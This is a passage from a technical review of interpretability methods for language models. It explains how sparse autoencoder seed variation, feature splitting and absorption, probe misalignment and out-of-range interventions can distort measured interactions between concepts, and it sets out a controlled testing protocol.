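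| Remaining error | Left out | MLPs outside the circuit run normally | Counted as unexplained |

The choice of baseline is easy to overlook because it covers two decisions, what counts as a score of zero and what replaces a removed component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists five options for the replacement: zero, an average, a value from another input, the constant that does the least damage, and random noise. Zero is common, but the paper notes that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for the model.

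How researchers treat reconstruction error can change a result. If they leave the unreconstructed part of an activation in place, a set of features can look sufficient even when much of the behaviour depends on what the features leave out. If they discard it, the model's performance drops for reasons unrelated to the features they are testing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) specifies that all its interventions keep the error and apply to every position except the first. Another team can repeat such an experiment with the error removed to check whether the conclusion holds.

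## When is a measured relation a product of the method?

Researchers infer the relation between two concepts by extracting features with some method and then changing those features. The changes may put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary inputs. Either step can make unrelated concepts look related or hide a relation that exists.

### Different seeds give different features

An SAE starts training from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs. Pairs of features recur even less often than single features. If each feature independently had a 30 percent chance of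 recurring, both members of a pair would recur 9 percent of the time.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur across SAEs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the output. The others have weak effects and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But different SAEs find the same small subspaces and divide them up differently, so these features aren't pure noise. In one plane, for example, one SAE might choose two perpendicular directions and another SAE two directions 60 degrees apart. The cosine between the two features would then be 0 in the first SAE and 0.5 in the second, although the model is the same.

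Two features from different seeds can also point in nearly the same direction but be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) tested whether ablating a feature has the same effect as ablating its match in another SAE. The study used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of numbers. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and matched them by direction with features in the other four. Li then compared how ablating each feature and ablating its match changed the output on held-out images. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from ablating the original feature. A match that changed the output in the same direction but only half as much would just pass.

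| Setting | Matched pairs that passed, of 2,560 |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) |

These passes weren't due to chance. When Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed, and none passed when the second SAE's directions stayed random.

A close direction was necessary but not sufficient. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strongest matches failed. Li explains why with a formula for the error at the edited layer:

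error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how similarly the two features' strengths vary across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose the directions almost coincide (c = 0.98) and the overall strengths are equal (r = 1), but the features are only partly active on the same inputs (ρ = 0.6). The error is then 0.82, far above the limit of 0.25. This cheap calculation gave the wrong prediction for only 23 to 34 pairs in each setting. Researchers who repeat a test on a pair of concepts with another SAE should therefore match features by when they are active as well as by direction.

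### Splitting, absorption and false exclusion

An SAE may also represent one concept with several features, which is called splitting. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes SAEs that split a two-valued attribute, the order of the names in the two-name task, into ten or more features, each active on a small set of examples that hardly overlapped with the others. A researcher who tested only one of these features might find a tenth of the concept's average effect and miss its interaction with another concept. If they tested two, they would find that the features are almost never active together, although both represent the same attribute.

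*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a related problem called feature sharding, in which features with nearly the same direction are active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Adding either direction to the activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active raised the model's score for "aim" by about 0.6 on average, and the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Co-activation alone would have suggested two separate concepts that exclude each other. Across the SAEs Zhang and Wang examined, 21.5 percent of feature pairs with closely aligned directions were active in largely separate places.

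In absorption, a general feature falls silent where a more specific one takes over. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this with features for the first letter of a word. Suppose an SAE has a feature for "starts with S" and another for "snake", whose direction also contains the information that the word starts with S. Activating both on the word "snake" would be wasteful, so the SAE learns to activate only the second. In a sample of 10,000 words, the result might be:

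| Words | Number | "Starts with S" | "Snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | 50 | Silent | Active |
| Other words that start with S | 950 | Active | Silent |
| All other words | 9,000 | Silent | Silent |

Every instance of "snake" starts with S, so the concept "snake" implies the concept "starts with S". But the features for these two concepts are never active together, which makes the concepts look mutually exclusive.

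Causal tests can be just as misleading. If the model has to spell "snake", ablating the "starts with S" feature changes nothing, because it is already inactive. Ablating "snake" removes the first letter, which makes it look as if the model works out the letter from the animal. Steering with both features adds the letter S twice. If once is enough, the four cells (neither feature, each alone, both) might be 0, 1, 1 and 1, which looks like redundancy between two separate concepts. All three results come from how the SAE divides up the information.

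Researchers can detect absorption by training a probe for a word's first letter and looking for words where the probe detects an S but the SAE's main S features don't activate. They can detect splitting by checking whether adding a second feature substantially improves detection of the letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) applies an existing criterion for this, an increase of more than 0.03 in the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. *A is for Absorption* found that changing an SAE's settings reduces absorption but doesn't eliminate it.

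### Features that match a concept but don't drive it

An SAE feature can match a concept's direction almost perfectly and never be active when the concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, showed this in a toy model whose true feature directions were known. The model stored 32 features in 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one on the model's activations, then paired each of the 22 features with the SAE feature closest in direction. Bal presented each true feature alone, checked whether its match was active, and measured the effect of removing the match.

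In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were never active, but only one of the 17 had a cosine of at least 0.90, the level Bal required to count a feature as found. In a second run, 18 matches in the degraded SAE reached 0.90, and three of them were never active. In the good SAE, all 22 reached it, but two were never active despite cosines above 0.999.

The two failures in the good SAE occurred because the toy model stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, like "French" and "dog" in the earlier example, and the SAE learned only one direction for each pair. An SAE feature can't have a negative strength, so it was active for only one member of the pair. Ablating it had no effect on the other member, but steering with a negative strength produced that member very precisely. A researcher who tested the pair only with ablation would conclude that one concept does nothing,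 even though steering shows that it has a strong effect. Bal used one seed per SAE and tested each feature alone, so the study doesn't measure how often such errors affect interactions.

The same problem may occur in a real model. In a public SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal looked for the feature that most closely matched each of 83 concepts. The same feature was the closest match for eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Using these matches to test how astronomy interacts with law would mean testing a feature against itself. But most of the matches were poor, and only seven of the 83 had a cosine of at least 0.5.

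Probes have a similar weakness, because a feature can change a probe's reading without changing the model's answer. Tiwari and colleagues removed several sets of 16 features from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and measured the effect on both.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the truth probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
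| High in both alignment and the answer's sensitivity | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted its reading three times as much as the features in the second row, but flipped half as many answers. Researchers who use a probe to check whether "truth" depends on another concept may therefore find a dependence that has little to do with the model's behaviour. The features a probe relies on can also be partly arbitrary. Tiwari and colleagues trained a second kind of probe with different penalties on large weights. Accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent, but the probe with the strongest penalty shared almost none of its 30 most important features with the probe trained without a penalty.

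### Interventions outside the normal range

A model's activations on ordinary inputs fill only part of the space of possible activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that steering with average differences, SAE reconstruction and DAS all produce activations outside that part. Combining two changes makes this more likely. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre.

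Moving an activation outside its normal range does no harm if the difference has no effect on later layers. It matters if the new activation switches on a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with a unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ when this sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 on all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit then outputs 0.5, which is enough to change the network's answer from B to A. The steering appears to work, but it acts through a unit that the network never uses to recognise A.

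Such a unit can also create a false interaction. Suppose the output is

a + b + 4 × ReLU(a + b − 1.5),

where a and b are the strengths of two concepts. Each can reach a strength of 1 in ordinary text, but when both are present, neither exceeds 0.7.

| Strength of each | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | +2 |

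In the second row, each concept has a normal strength on its own, but the synergy exists only in a state that ordinary text never produces.

To study how to recognise these cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had relied on them.

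Checking whether the altered activation looked normal did not help, because on a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to the normal activations than genuine successes were. A better test reran the model with each later neuron held within its normal range for that answer and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. Liu and Chen scored this test by how often it ranked a false success above a genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A test of two concepts is likely to produce such unusual combinations.

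Methods that search for an effective direction are especially vulnerable. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with easily detectable pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on those pathways. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a version of DAS barred from using the most obvious directions, which showed signs of the problem in about 30 percent of its successes on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B.

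### Why both concepts have to change together

Changing one concept at a time can leave an interaction undetected, however many strengths researchers try. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains this with two components, A and B, where A feeds into B. Suppose B normally takes the same value as A, both start at 0, and the output contains an interaction equal to A × (B − A). If researchers change only A, B changes to match it, so B − A stays at 0. If they change only B, A stays at 0. The interaction term is therefore 0 in both cases, whatever the size of the change.

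| Experiment | A | B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A and let B follow | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Change only B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Change both | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The interaction is zero in every experiment that changes only one component, so explanations with and without it fit those experiments equally well.

In real models, the interaction can be much harder to see when only one component changes, though it doesn't vanish completely. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of them, the kind of interaction they expected single changes to miss was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both components changed as when only one did.

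Changing both can also show that an interaction is small. On the task with two names, changing an earlier attention head altered a later head's effect by only 2.6 percent of that effect's typical size in the median run. Kadu and colleagues repeated the test on 24 new prompts, using criteria fixed in advance, and again found a small change.

### A complete test for one pair of concepts

Suppose researchers suspect that a model's "short answer" feature has a stronger effect when its "Spanish" feature is active. Before the experiment, they should write down the output they will measure, such as the log-odds that the model stops after one sentence. They should also write down the expected sign of the interaction contrast and the smallest contrast that would matter, say 0.2. Finally, they should set aside some prompts for the final test.

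They then validate each concept alone. The "Spanish" feature should be active on Spanish text about any subject, including subjects where a more specific feature might have absorbed it. Adding the feature should make the output more Spanish, removing it should make it less so, and the text should stay coherent in both cases. The direction of each change also matters. In an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing 16 features related to truth flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The removal pushed the model toward "False" without making it more accurate.

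Next, the researchers vary both concepts together. Testing five strengths of each concept gives 25 combinations, which should stay within the range that occurs when both concepts are present in ordinary text. Kadu and colleagues show that four strengths of each are enough to identify every interaction up to the third power. If the features come from a TopK SAE, the researchers should also record the features' scores before the SAE selects the highest ones, because one small change can replace several active features.

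The way the contrast grows with strength can show where it comes from. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit for the interaction between a component and its bypass, and the same algebra applies to two concept vectors added at one layer:

|contrast| ≤ size of change A × size of change B × greatest curvature of the later layers.

If the curvature is roughly constant, halving both changes cuts the contrast to a quarter of its original size. If the contrast disappears instead, as in the example with strengths of 1 and 0.7, the cause is probably a threshold, and the researchers should check whether ordinary inputs ever cross it.

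Because later layers are nonlinear, almost any two large changes will interact a little. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with random directions in place of each concept. Kadu and colleagues used 200 random directions in each run. The random changes must be the same length as the real ones, and using the same number of features doesn't guarantee this. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9 percent of the activation's length, while removing a different set of 16 took away 5.7 percent.

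Random directions are a weak control because they usually have little effect on the output. A stricter control uses pairs of unrelated real features that match the tested pair in how often they are active together and in their separate effects. If a fifth of these pairs have contrasts as large as the one between "Spanish" and "short answer", that contrast isn't evidence of a special relation.

To check that the result doesn't depend on one dictionary, the researchers repeat the test with SAEs trained from several seeds, and with directions from a different method, such as average differences in activations between texts. They should adjust the strengths so that each version of a concept has the same effect alone, because a longer vector could otherwise produce a larger contrast. If another SAE has split "short answer" into several features, they should change the whole group. Finally, they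 run the test on the prompts they set aside, ideally with new subjects and wording.

The number of pairs tested also matters. An SAE with 16,384 features has

16,384 × 16,383 / 2 ≈ 134 million pairs.

If none of 134 million pairs were related, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would still flag over 1.3 million of them. If one pair in a million were truly related, there would be about 134 real relations, at most about one in every 10,000 flagged. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5 percent, each pair would need a p-value below about 4 in 10 billion. Comparing a result with 200 random directions can't meet that threshold, because the lowest p-value it can give is 1/201, or about 0.005.

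A practical solution is to use a measure that takes little compute to choose, say, 100 promising pairs, then test only those on new inputs. The threshold for each pair is then 0.05/100, or 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 random directions. Researchers who start with a single hypothesis don't need this correction, unless they chose the pair after looking through many others.

| Result | Verdict |
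|---|---|
| One of the concepts fails its own test | No conclusion about the pair |
| The contrast appears only at abnormal strengths | A property of the network that may play no part in ordinary use |
| Matched unrelated pairs have equally large contrasts | No evidence of a special relation |
| The contrast appears with only one SAE | Probably a product of that SAE |
| The contrast passes every control and recurs on new inputs | An interaction in this model, for this output and this kind of input |
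| The contrast is reliably smaller than 0.2 | No interaction large enough to matter, if the test can detect one of that size |

### What models with known structure can validate

The last verdict requires evidence that the test would find an interaction if there were one. An ordinary language model can't provide it, because nobody knows which interactions the model contains. Researchers can instead use Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into a transformer, so they know what each part of the network does.

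Most Tracr models are poor tests of whether a method can find interactions, because they contain almost none. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and its bypass in 129 Tracr models, and it was essentially zero throughout 99 of them. Tracr stores each variable in directions perpendicular to those of the other variables, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. These models can be used to test whether a method reports interactions that don't exist, but not whether it distinguishes interaction from interference, since their variables don't overlap. Toy models like Bal's have overlapping features with known directions, but are far simpler than a language model.

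Researchers could adapt Liu and Chen's approach to plant a known interaction in a real language model. They could add a unit that is active only when "Spanish" and "short answer" are both strong, and that raises the output by a chosen amount. A good test should detect this interaction, estimate its size correctly, and find no change in pairs that the unit doesn't affect. Researchers could then weaken the planted interaction to find the smallest one the test detects. If the test misses planted contrasts below 0.5, it can't rule out a natural contrast of 0.2.

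A planted interaction can validate a test only for interactions of the same kind, and it doesn't show how common those interactions are in unmodified models. Liu and Chen applied the test they had used on unmodified models to their planted pathways. The test caught 80 to 94 percent of the false successes when the pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6 percent when the neurons stayed within it. If they had planted only pathways of the first kind, the test would have looked highly reliable.
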